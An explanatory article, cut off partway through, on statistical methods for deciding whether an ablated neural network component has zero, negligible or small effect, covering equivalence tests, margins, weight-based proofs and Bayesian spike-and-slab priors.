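# How to test whether a neural network component has a small but nonzero effect

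## What a component's effect is, and what it means for it to be zero

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small computations, with numerical settings determined by training on data. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In their most common experiment, called ablation, they replace one part's output with a value that should carry no information about the task, such as zero, and measure how much the network's output changes. Often it barely changes. The part may then have a small effect or none, or the measurements may be too coarse to tell. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to delete the part and to a researcher who wants to leave it out of an explanation of the network's behaviour.

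Statistics alone can't settle the matter, because "effect" and "zero" each cover several quantities, and on the same network these can disagree.

### Components and ablation

The smallest part is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, s)$, which outputs the sum $s$ when positive and 0 otherwise. A unit's output on a particular input is its activation.

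Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer adds something to this vector. Attention heads carry information between positions, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, work on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

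Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction on the list is one feature. Neurons, heads, edges and features all count as components here because a researcher can intervene on each of them separately.

Let $m(x)$ be some measure of the intact network's output on input $x$, and $m_{\text{abl}}(x)$ the same measure after the ablation. The effect of the component on that input is

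$$\Delta(x) = m(x) - m_{\text{abl}}(x).$$

A positive effect means that the component raised the measure. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so signs need checking before anyone compares papers.)

The formula gives a number only once the researcher has chosen the component, the replacement, the inputs and the output measure. For example, Shi and colleagues examine a task in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and has to continue with a plausible year. The output measure is the difference between the probability that the model gives to years after 73 and the probability that it gives to earlier ones. To get the replacement value, the researcher runs the model on the same prompt with 1901 in place of 1973 and copies the component's activation. "The effect of this head" then means its effect on that difference, over a set of such prompts, when its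 activations are replaced with those from the 1901 versions.

Changing one item on that list can make a zero effect nonzero. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) discusses units whose incoming weights are all zero and whose bias is positive. Such a unit outputs the same constant on every input. Replacing its output with the mean has exactly zero effect, because the mean is that constant. Replacing it with 0 removes the constant from the next layer's input, which will usually change the network's output. The choice of inputs matters too. A feature that is active only on computer code has no effect over a set of English sentences, even if it has a large effect elsewhere.

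Even a fully specified effect has a different value for each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) therefore argue that a component's effect is a random variable that depends on the draw of the input and of the replacement, rather than a fixed property of the component. When they computed exact effects for edges of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most a fifth of inputs can have an effect of the opposite sign to the mean.

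### Three ways to summarise many effects

The simplest summary is the signed mean, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)]$, the average effect with plus and minus signs kept. Méloux and colleagues treat this population average as the implicit target of circuit discovery. It is suited to testing whether the component improves the network's overall performance on a task. However, positive and negative effects can cancel. A head that adds 2 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half changes the score on every prompt, but its signed mean is zero.

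The mean absolute change, $\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta(x)|$, ignores the sign of each change, so positive and negative changes can't cancel. Shi and colleagues use it to look for superfluous edges by removing an edge from a circuit and averaging the absolute change in the score. It still misses any effect that the score doesn't measure. If the score is the probability of the correct token, an ablation that only moves probability from one wrong token to another leaves the score unchanged.

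Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids that by comparing the whole probability distribution $p$ of the intact network with the distribution $q$ of the ablated one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. The researcher then averages it over inputs. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Two quirks matter for small effects. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so a KL of zero doesn't mean that the logits stayed put. And for small changes KL grows with the square of the change, which means that halving a small shift in the logits cuts the divergence to about a quarter. A KL value of 0.00001 looks like nothing and may correspond to a logit shift of 0.01.

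The mean absolute change and KL are never negative, and each is positive if the output it measures changes on even one sampled input, so testing either against zero is nearly pointless. If the mean absolute change is 0.001 and its confidence interval excludes zero, this shows only that some input's output changed, which was already plain from the individual inputs. The signed mean can be positive or negative, so ordinary significance tests do make sense for it. But a signed mean that is indistinguishable from zero is compatible with large effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

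### Four kinds of zero

A network with two units is enough to show the possible cases. It has two inputs, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1, and it answers yes or no to the question of whether $u$ is larger than $v$. A direct path from the inputs does most of the work, and two ReLU units add to it:

$$A=\max(0,\;u+v-1),\qquad B=\max(0,\;-u-v-1),$$

$$z=(u-v)+0.02\,A+3\,B.$$

Here $z$ is the logit for "yes", and the logit for "no" is always 0. The output measure is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so it equals $z$ when $u$ is larger and $-z$ when $v$ is larger. The ablation sets a unit to 0.

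| Kind of zero | Unit | Inputs $(u, v)$ | Effects | Signed mean | Mean absolute change | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural zero | B | any valid input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero on the inputs tested | A | (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero on average | A | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | +0.01, −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.000012 |
| Small but nonzero | A | (1, 0.5), (1, 0.8) | +0.01, +0.016 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000022 |

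Unit B has a structural zero, meaning that the weights make its effect exactly zero. The sum inside its brackets is at most −1 for every valid input, so the unit never activates and its large outgoing weight of 3 always multiplies zero. Unit A would also have a structural zero if its outgoing weight were 0 instead of 0.02. It would still activate, but its activation would be multiplied by 0.

Unit A fills the other three rows with the same weights and different choices of inputs. It is inactive whenever $u+v$ is at most 1, so its measured effect is zero on a test set made up of such inputs. When it is active, it pushes towards "yes" regardless of the right answer, which helps on some inputs and hurts on others. These effects can cancel over a whole population as well as over two convenient points. If $u$ and $v$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the signed mean over the population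 is exactly zero by symmetry, while the mean absolute change is about 0.0033. Collecting more data would only make the researcher more confident that the signed mean is zero.

A transformer's architecture creates some structural zeros. For example, a last-layer head's output at the third token is added only to the vector at that position, so it doesn't affect the logits at the final position. Apart from such cases, exact zeros are probably rare. A transformer rescales its residual stream before each layer uses it, so a component that writes in a direction no later weight uses will usually still change the scale of everything else slightly. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions that, unlike ReLU, almost never output exactly 0.

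### Why refuting absence is easier than proving it

A single input can show that a component's effect is not exactly zero everywhere, if the output on that input changes by more than rounding error (the noise in the last digits of a computer's arithmetic). No further data can reverse that conclusion. For unit A, the input (1, 0.5) is enough.

Test runs can prove that a component has no effect only if they cover every possible input. A toy network with two binary inputs can be tested completely in four runs. A language model has too many possible prompts to test them all, even if the prompts are only a few tokens long.

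A sample with no changes does still put a limit on how common the changes can be. Suppose the component affects a share $p$ of inputs. The probability that $n$ independent inputs all miss that share is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 10,000 independent inputs changes, the affected share is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. On a system that handles a million inputs a day, 0.03% is 300 of them.

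The rule limits how many inputs the component affects, but by itself it doesn't limit how much it affects them. A probability can change by at most 1, so if the component affects fewer than 0.03% of inputs, the mean absolute change in probability is below 0.0003. Logits are unbounded, so the data are also consistent with a component that does nothing on ordinary text but has a large effect on one rare phrase.

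The rule of three also holds only for inputs drawn independently from the population that the claim is about. Testing ten thousand fillings of one sentence template supports a claim only about that template. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example, although it concerns a classifier's inputs and not its internal parts. The classifier, a decision tree, recognises digits from sixteen image blocks with four possible values each. On 510 held-out inputs, eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction, so the other five look dispensable. Over all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations that the interface admits, fifteen blocks are necessary. The held-out test therefore missed four necessary blocks, and for each of them Simas gives a pair of inputs that shows the deletion failing. With 510 inputs, the rule of three gives a limit of about 0.6%, but that limit applies only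 to inputs drawn the same way, and held-out digits are far from a random draw from the 4.3 billion combinations.

The same asymmetry appears in the theory of computation. Simas proves that checking a single deletion is coNP-complete when the function is given as a compact circuit. A counterexample is therefore quick to verify once found, but there is no known general way to give a short proof that none exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, find a similar divide in networks made of plain layers of neurons. They distinguish local claims, about a finite set of known inputs, from global claims, about all possible inputs. Deciding whether some circuit of limited size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete for local claims, and for global claims it belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder.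 These are worst-case results, so a given trained network may be easier to analyze.

### Proofs from the weights

We can sometimes prove from a network's weights that a component has exactly zero effect. For a ReLU unit, the method of Serra and colleagues (2020) looks for the largest sum the unit can receive over all valid inputs. If that maximum is zero or less, the unit outputs 0 on every valid input, so deleting it changes nothing. For unit B above, the sum $-u-v-1$ is largest at $u=v=0$, where it equals −1, so B always outputs 0. Deeper in a network, the sum depends on earlier ReLUs, each of which may be on or off. The method represents each of these switches as a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer linear programming solver. The solver doesn't need to find the exact maximum, because a negative upper bound is enough to prove that the unit is silent, and one valid input with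 a positive sum is enough to prove that it isn't.

Serra and colleagues' results suggest that silent units rarely arise on their own. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 31 networks for each setting. With no penalty on the size of the weights, they could remove no units at any of the three widths they tried. With a mild penalty on the weights' absolute size, they could remove about 19 units from the first layer and 11 from the second in networks with 100 units per layer. Accuracy was 98.14% with the penalty and 98.00% without it. Their method can also remove certain units that are always active, by adjusting the weights of other units to compensate. A unit can therefore be exactly removable even if ablating it alone would change the output, so the number of units removed isn't necessarily the number with zero effect.

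*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster version. It first runs the training images through the network and rules out every unit that is on for some images and off for others. The images can't prove that the remaining units are always on or always off, so a solver checks them. The method handled networks of five layers with 100 units, or two layers with 800. In MNIST classifiers whose weight penalty did not worsen accuracy, it could remove roughly 20% of the neurons.

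In recent work on circuit discovery with guarantees, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) fix everything outside a circuit to a constant and use a verification program to check whether the circuit's logits stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's. The check covers every point in a continuous region around the chosen inputs. Passing it proves that the difference in logits is within $\delta$ throughout that region, but not that it is exactly zero. To run the check, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use the verifier to bound the distance between the two sets of logits.

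They compared this with the usual practice of checking the tolerance on sampled inputs. Circuits from the sampling method stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 19.2% on MNIST, and only 9.5% on TaxiNet, a dataset of real-world images. The verified circuits always did, and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components against 16 on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that seeing no change on the samples is a weak basis for calling the rest of a network idle, even on inputs very close to those samples.

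The proof shows that the discarded parts together affect the output by at most $\delta$ within the region, which would justify calling them negligible if $\delta$ is small enough for the purpose. This bound can't distinguish a small effect from none, and it doesn't apply outside the region. It also doesn't limit the effect of discarding a single component. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six nodes in which discarding five of them together leaves the output unchanged on every input, but discarding one of those five alone changes it on half the inputs.

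The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does not prove that a component has no effect. The method reruns a circuit-discovery algorithm on many random subsets of its example inputs and labels each component as certified in, certified out, or undecided. "Certified out" means that, with high confidence, the component would stay out if a limited number of examples were added, removed or swapped. For GPT-2 small, the underlying algorithm keeps the highest-scoring fraction of edges, so an edge can be certified out because its effect is reliably smaller than the effects of other edges.

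The verified bounds take so long to compute that they are limited to small vision models for now. Hadad and colleagues needed between 3 and 50 minutes to certify a single circuit against changes in the input, and up to about 90 minutes against changes in the replacement values, while sampling took under a second. They acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. So a researcher who sees no effect from a head or feature in a large language model will usually have shown this only for the inputs sampled, unless the model's wiring happens to prove it for all inputs.

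## The view that zero is the wrong target: measure the effect against a margin

Because it is so hard to establish that an effect is exactly zero, some statisticians would instead estimate the effect, report an interval of plausible values, and ask whether the effect is large enough to matter. This requires a margin, the smallest effect that would matter for the purpose at hand. Psychologists worked out most of this argument decades before researchers began ablating attention heads.

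### Why an average effect is almost never exactly zero

Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that the "point null", the hypothesis that two groups have exactly zero difference, is practically always false in social science. A child's speed at naming colours depends on many things. Two groups of children would have exactly the same average speed only if all of those things were equal on average or their differences cancelled exactly. Meehl and David Lykken had data on over 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% of pairs had a statistically significant association.

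In 1994 the psychologist Jacob Cohen argued in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* that if the hypothesis of no effect is always false, a large enough sample will always reject it, so rejecting it is not much of a discovery. Meehl concluded that better data can make for a weaker test, because a theory that predicts only the direction of a difference has about an even chance of success once the sample is large enough, even if the theory is worthless. The same is true of the claim that a head helps with translation, if the researcher checks only whether ablating the head lowers the score.

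Part of this argument doesn't carry over to neural networks. Meehl's associations arose because people's traits and circumstances are correlated. An ablation is an experiment that changes one component and leaves the inputs and the weights alone, so there is no such background correlation to pick up. Cohen allowed that a null of exactly zero may be valid in randomized experiments, and he wrote that it can be true in the "bowels of a computer processor", which is where a trained network runs. The silent ReLU units that Serra and colleagues found are exceptions to his rule.

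The point about cancellation does apply here. If a component has an effect on any input, its mean signed effect is zero only if the positive and negative effects cancel exactly. The effects of unit A in the toy network cancelled because its inputs were constructed to be symmetrical. Ordinary text has no such symmetry, and nothing in training pushes a head towards exact cancellation.

Replication Index's *The Earth is Flat* (2019) defends the ordinary test by arguing that researchers mostly use it to learn an effect's direction, which nobody knows in advance. This seems right, and direction matters for components, since a head that hurts performance is a better candidate for deletion than one that helps. But an engineer who knows the direction still doesn't know whether the effect is large enough to matter.

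### Three tests on the same two heads

A researcher ablates two hypothetical attention heads, A and B, and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This log-probability is the usual language-modelling loss with its sign reversed, so an effect of 0.004 means that ablating the head raises the loss by 0.004 nats and lowers the correct token's probability by about 0.4%. Both heads have this mean effect, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. The researcher tests head A on 10,000 prompts and head B on 400, having decided beforehand that a mean effect smaller than 0.01 in either direction doesn't matter.

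For scale, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports the effects of ablating heads of GPT-2 small on a word-copying task. Randomly drawn heads had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and the five heads Huang had selected as most influential averaged 0.412 nats.

The ordinary test here is a paired one. The researcher runs every prompt through the intact and the ablated network and keeps the differences. If $\bar d$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation over $n$ prompts, then

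$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad z=\frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

and an absolute $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing removes the large differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose that log-probabilities vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and that the two runs correlate at 0.995. The differences then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1-2\times0.995}=0.10$. A researcher who ran the intact network on one set of prompts and the ablated network on another would need 200 times as many prompts in each set for the same precision.

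To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard way of doing this, called two one-sided tests (TOST). The hypothesis to reject is now that the effect is at least as large as the margin $\delta$, in one direction or the other:

$$z_L=\frac{\bar d+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\ge 1.645,\qquad z_U=\frac{\bar d-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\le-1.645.$$

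The first inequality rules out effects of $-\delta$ or below, and the second rules out effects of $+\delta$ or above. Both hold exactly when the 90% interval, $\bar d\pm1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate. An effect can't be too high and too low at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring it negligible stays at or below 5%.

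A minimum-effect test instead has the null hypothesis that the effect lies within the margin. The researcher rejects this if $|\bar d|$ exceeds $\delta$ by more than 1.645 standard errors. Cohen recommended null hypotheses of this kind, which cover a range of values instead of a point. He credited the idea to Serlin and Lapsley, who proposed what they called the good-enough principle in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, a reply to Meehl.

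| | Head A (10,000 prompts) | Head B (400 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Standard error | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Paired test against zero | z = 4: nonzero | z = 0.8: not shown |
| 90% interval | 0.0024 to 0.0056 | −0.0042 to 0.0122 |
| TOST, margin 0.01 | z = 14 and −6: negligible | z = 2.8 and −1.2: not shown |
| Minimum-effect test, margin 0.01 | z = −6: not shown | z = −1.2: not shown |

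Head A's effect is both nonzero and negligible, as one should expect of most minor components when there are enough prompts. Head B has the same estimated effect, but the tests don't show that its effect is nonzero or that it is negligible. Because $z_L$ passes, the data rule out harm of 0.01 nats or more, but they don't rule out an equally large benefit. If the researcher wrote "head B has no effect (p = 0.42)", the claim would be unjustified, because the interval extends to three times the effect she measured for head A.

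The Bayesian counterpart is the region of practical equivalence, which the psychologist John Kruschke popularised. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for the effect, updates it on the data, and takes the interval containing the most probable 95% of the resulting distribution. If the interval lies entirely inside the region from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, she accepts the effect as practically zero. If it lies entirely outside, she rejects practical equivalence. If it overlaps the edge, she withholds judgement.

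With a flat prior, head A's interval runs from 0.0020 to 0.0060, inside the region. Head B's runs from −0.0058 to 0.0138 and overlaps the edge. The verdicts match those of TOST here, although a 95% interval is slightly harder to fit inside the region than TOST's 90% interval. The Bayesian version also gives the probability that an effect is negligible, which is about 88% for head B under the flat prior. However, a smooth prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability, so this method can't support that hypothesis either. Evaluating it for the same two heads requires a Bayes factor and a different prior.

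### How many prompts each verdict needs

Head B's trouble is sample size, which the researcher can work out in advance. To detect an effect, she needs $\bar d$ to land above 1.96 standard errors. It will do so 80% of the time if the true effect lies a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting the true effect of 0.004 equal to $(1.96+0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.10}{0.004}\right)^2\approx4{,}900.$$

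For equivalence, suppose first that the true effect is zero. The estimate can now stray too far on either side, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% for each side, and 1.28 takes the place of 0.84:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.28)\times0.10}{0.01}\right)^2\approx860.$$

This agrees with Lakens's tables, which list 1,713 observations in each of two separate groups for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, and half as many when the observations are paired.

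If the true effect is 0.004, it is only 0.006 from the nearer edge of the margin, which raises the requirement to $((1.645+0.84)\times0.10/0.006)^2$, or about 1,700 prompts. The test against the far edge will almost never fail. Showing that this head's effect is negligible takes far less data than showing that it is nonzero. With 2,000 prompts, the equivalence test would succeed about 85% of the time and the test against zero about 43% of the time. Many heads should therefore be shown to be negligible without anyone having shown whether their effect is nonzero.

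A small sample may be unable to show equivalence whatever the data look like. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, test whether language models that play survey respondents reproduce the effects measured in real people. No comparison can pass unless the margin exceeds 1.645 standard errors of the human result, a threshold they call the precision floor. At a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, 63% of the human results they examined were too imprecise for any simulation to pass. In the example with the heads, the floor equals the margin at about 270 prompts. Head B was tested on 400, just above that minimum, and with that many prompts even a head with a true mean effect of zero would pass only about 28% of the time.

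Precision gets expensive quickly. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, and a margin of 0.001 would take about 86,000.

### Measures that cannot be negative

All of this assumes that the effect can be positive or negative. The mean absolute change and KL divergence can't be negative, so a single changed output is enough to show that the true mean isn't zero. A t-test of either one against zero can mislead in both directions, because it allows for scatter around zero, while a measure that is never negative would be zero every time if its true mean were zero.

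Suppose that head B's 400 differences follow a bell curve. Their signed mean gives $z=0.8$. Their absolute values have a mean of about 0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.060, which gives a $t$ of about 26. A head with a signed mean of exactly zero would produce practically the same large $t$, because it reflects only the spread of the differences.

Suppose a head changes the output on only one of 400 prompts, by an amount $c$. The mean absolute change is $c/400$, and its standard error is also $c/400$, so $t=1$ however large $c$ is. A researcher going by the t-test would report no significant effect, although the change on that prompt proves the head has an effect.

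To test whether a measure such as KL divergence is small, the researcher computes an upper confidence limit for its mean and checks whether that limit lies below the margin. She needs only one of the two one-sided tests, since the measure can't be negative. If she halves the logit shift she will tolerate, she must cut the KL margin to a quarter.

### Prompts that are not independent

Like the rule of three, the formula $s/\sqrt n$ assumes independent prompts, but prompts made from one template tend to share its peculiarities. Huang's copying prompts all consist of four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the right answer is the fourth word. The 95% interval for the five selected heads, 0.353 to 0.474 nats, therefore reflects variation in the choice of words. Adding more prompts of the same form wouldn't make it cover variation between this kind of copying and other kinds.

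With several templates, the researcher can estimate the damage. Let $k$ be the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ the share of the variance in effects that lies between templates. The effective number of independent prompts is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose head A's 10,000 prompts were 500 fillings of each of 20 templates, with $\rho$ at only 0.05. The divisor is about 26, which leaves 385 effective prompts. The standard error rises from 0.001 to about 0.005, so neither of head A's verdicts holds any longer, and it is in the same position as head B. More fillings won't fix this, because with 20 templates and this $\rho$ the effective number can never exceed 400. The researcher needs more templates. If her results also shift between whole sets of prompts, that is a further source of error.

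Zhang and Yang (2026) handle the problem sensibly in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of language models that grade research proposals. Each proposal has several scores, so they resample whole proposals to get confidence intervals. They also made 62 rewritten versions of their proposals and didn't count these as extra samples.

### What the early head ablations showed

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested single attention heads in a trained English-to-French translation model by replacing the output of one head at a time with zeros. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), 8 changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) when removed one at a time,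 and 4 of those 8 changes were increases. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

This is reasonable evidence that the 8 heads have a nonzero effect on BLEU, allowing for about one false alarm in 96 tests at that level. The tests leave the other 88 unresolved. Most of their observed changes were within 0.15 BLEU, which may well be negligible for a translation system, but Michel and colleagues set no margin and gave no intervals for single heads. Changes of the same size also differed in significance. Removing any one of three heads raised BLEU by 0.15, but only one of those changes was significant.

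The gap is easier to see in their experiment on BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed all but one head from one layer at a time and reported the best result for each of the 12 layers. None of the changes in accuracy was significant at p < 0.01, including a drop of 0.96 percentage points in the ninth layer. That drop is over 90 additional errors on a validation set of roughly 9,800 sentence pairs. If their t-test treated the two runs as independent samples, a model with accuracy around 84% would have had to lose about 1.3 points for the drop to be significant.

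Michel and colleagues also removed heads from the whole network together, in order of an importance score. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. Evidently, heads that seem dispensable when removed one at a time can't all be removed together.

*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) repeated the single-head ablation on a model that writes summaries and found no significant change in summary quality for any head. The paper concludes that attention heads "do not affect model performance". Its tests could not establish that, because a real effect can also give a non-significant result when the measurement is too noisy. The mistake is also common outside machine learning. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words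 "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test.

Coarse output measures can also hide effects. On Huang's arithmetic task, GPT-2 small got 0% of answers exactly right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and ablating a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers. Log-probability registers effects in both cases. An equivalence test on arithmetic accuracy would classify every harmful ablation as negligible, which is a reason to check that a measure has room to change before setting a margin for it.

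### Where the margin comes from

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to choose the margin, and the verdict depends on that choice. With the same data, Head A's effect is negligible at a margin of 0.01 but large enough to matter at a margin of 0.002, where it passes the minimum-effect test with $z=2$.

A researcher who tests against zero and treats non-significant heads as idle is still using a margin, but one that depends on the size of her dataset. With 400 prompts, a head reaches significance only if its measured effect exceeds 0.0098 nats. With 10,000 prompts, the threshold is 0.0020 nats.

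Shao and colleagues recommend taking the margin from the intended use and fixing it in advance, in the units of the quantity compared. An engineer who wants to delete 20 heads and can accept a total rise in loss of 0.05 nats might set a margin of 0.0025 nats per head, assuming that the increases are additive. Testing against that margin would take about 13,700 prompts per head if the true effects are zero. Head A's interval includes 0.0025, so its 10,000 prompts don't show whether its effect is within this engineer's margin.

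Researchers who want to explain a network often have no such budget. In such cases, Lakens proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect one has the resources to study, which is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people in each of two groups. But a smaller study then gets a wider margin, so larger effects count as negligible because the researcher collected less data. This may be tolerable in psychology, where participants are expensive, but running extra prompts usually costs little.

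Another option is to calibrate the margin on cases known to have no effect. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, did this for a robot-control network with two output branches, one for the arm's joint angles and one for the position of its hand. When there are two ways round an obstacle, the branches may produce different routes. Sun and colleagues gave both branches the same random numbers as an extra input and measured how much more often than chance their routes then matched. They proved that numbers supplied in this way would have exactly zero effect on an ideally trained network. In the networks they trained, sensitivity to the numbers fell about 260-fold over 50,000 training steps without reaching zero.

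They therefore tested for equivalence, with a margin of 2% of the effect's possible maximum. In controls where the effect had to be zero by design, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors never exceeded 1.44% of that maximum, and the weakest mechanism they treated as real had an effect of 5.93%. The effect of the extra numbers fell within the margin. Expressing the effect as a share of its maximum was a good precaution, because if both branches always take the same route, they can't agree more often than chance predicts, and the raw effect would be tiny whatever the mechanism.

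Any margin between 1.44% and 5.93% would have separated the controls from that weakest mechanism, which makes the choice much less arbitrary. Sun and colleagues do, however, justify the margin with control results from the same study, even though they call it prespecified. It would be cleaner to measure the controls first, fix the margin, and then test the component on new data. A margin based on controls also marks the smallest effect that the method can distinguish from no effect, which may be larger or smaller than the smallest effect that matters.

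The method also needs controls whose estimated effects vary. Sun and colleagues' networks choose routes at random, so the estimates vary even when the true effect is zero. In a language model, a last-layer head at an earlier position has exactly zero effect on the final token for every prompt, so calibrating on it would give a margin the size of a rounding error.

A researcher who can't justify a margin can still report an exclusion bound, the smallest margin at which her data would pass. For a symmetric margin, this is $|\bar d|+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, or 0.0056 for head A and 0.0122 for head B. Zhang and Yang report such bounds. They tested whether giving an old and a new version of a grading model the same background facts would narrow the gap between the two versions' scores. They estimated an effect of 0.060 standard deviations and state that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more. They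 also report the smallest effect that their study had an 80% chance of detecting. For head B, the corresponding figure would be 0.014 nats.

Readers can compare an exclusion bound with whatever margin suits their purpose. The researcher can't use the bound to set her own margin, because every dataset passes a test at a margin just above its own bound. Shao and colleagues show how much choosing the margin after seeing the data can distort results. They counted how often GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments matched the human result within the margin while a constant guess of zero did not. With the margin fixed at 0.20 standard deviations, a simulation that ignored the experimental treatment would be expected to do this by chance in 1.58 of 156 comparisons. If the analyst may pick a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the expected number is 48.9.

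Even a well-chosen margin limits only the quantity it applies to, such as the mean effect. Suppose ablating a head does nothing on 99.6% of prompts but lowers the correct token's log-probability by 1 nat on the other 0.4%, which cuts the token's probability by almost two thirds. The mean effect is 0.004 nats and the standard deviation is 0.063, so a head much like this could produce head A's figures and pass the equivalence test. An engineer who worries about rare failures needs a second margin, such as a limit on the share of prompts where the log-probability changes by more than half a nat.

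No margin can settle whether a connection exists at all. Lakens states that an equivalence test can't support the claim that an effect is exactly zero, and Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, list "negligible" and "exactly zero" as different claims that call for different methods.

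## The view that exact zero is a hypothesis to be weighed: Bayesian variable-selection priors

Variable selection is the problem of deciding which candidate predictors belong in a regression. Statisticians who work on it treat an effect of exactly zero as a separate hypothesis and give it a probability before seeing the data.

Bayesian variable-selection priors have to give exact zero its own positive probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Under a smooth prior, exact zero starts with no probability and stays there, even if a billion prompts give an estimate of 0.000. If it starts at 50%, or at 5%, the data can raise or lower that figure.

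Johnson (2013), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests*, uses a medical example to show what weighing the hypothesis of zero effect adds to a significance test. A standard treatment works for 25% of patients. Thirty patients take it together with a new drug, and seven respond. A significance test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the drug adds nothing. To measure how well the data support that hypothesis, Johnson compares it with the hypothesis that the drug raises the success rate to 40%. Seven responses are 6.3 times as probable at 25% as at 40%, so someone who gave the two hypotheses equal odds should now be 86% sure that the drug adds nothing. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of 40%. With 26% as the alternative, it would have been 1.03, which is almost no evidence either way.

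### From prior odds to an inclusion probability

The ratio in Johnson's example is a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For an ablated head, there is no single alternative to zero like the 40% in that example, so a spike-and-slab prior uses a wide distribution, called the slab, over the values the effect might take if the head does something. The spike is a lump of probability at zero.

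Let $\omega$ be the prior probability that the effect belongs to the slab, and BF the Bayes factor for the slab against the spike. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor,

$$\frac{P(\text{slab}\mid\bar d)}{P(\text{spike}\mid\bar d)}=\mathrm{BF}\times\frac{\omega}{1-\omega},$$

and solving for the probability gives the posterior inclusion probability:

$$P(\text{slab}\mid\bar d)=\frac{\omega\,\mathrm{BF}}{\omega\,\mathrm{BF}+1-\omega}.$$

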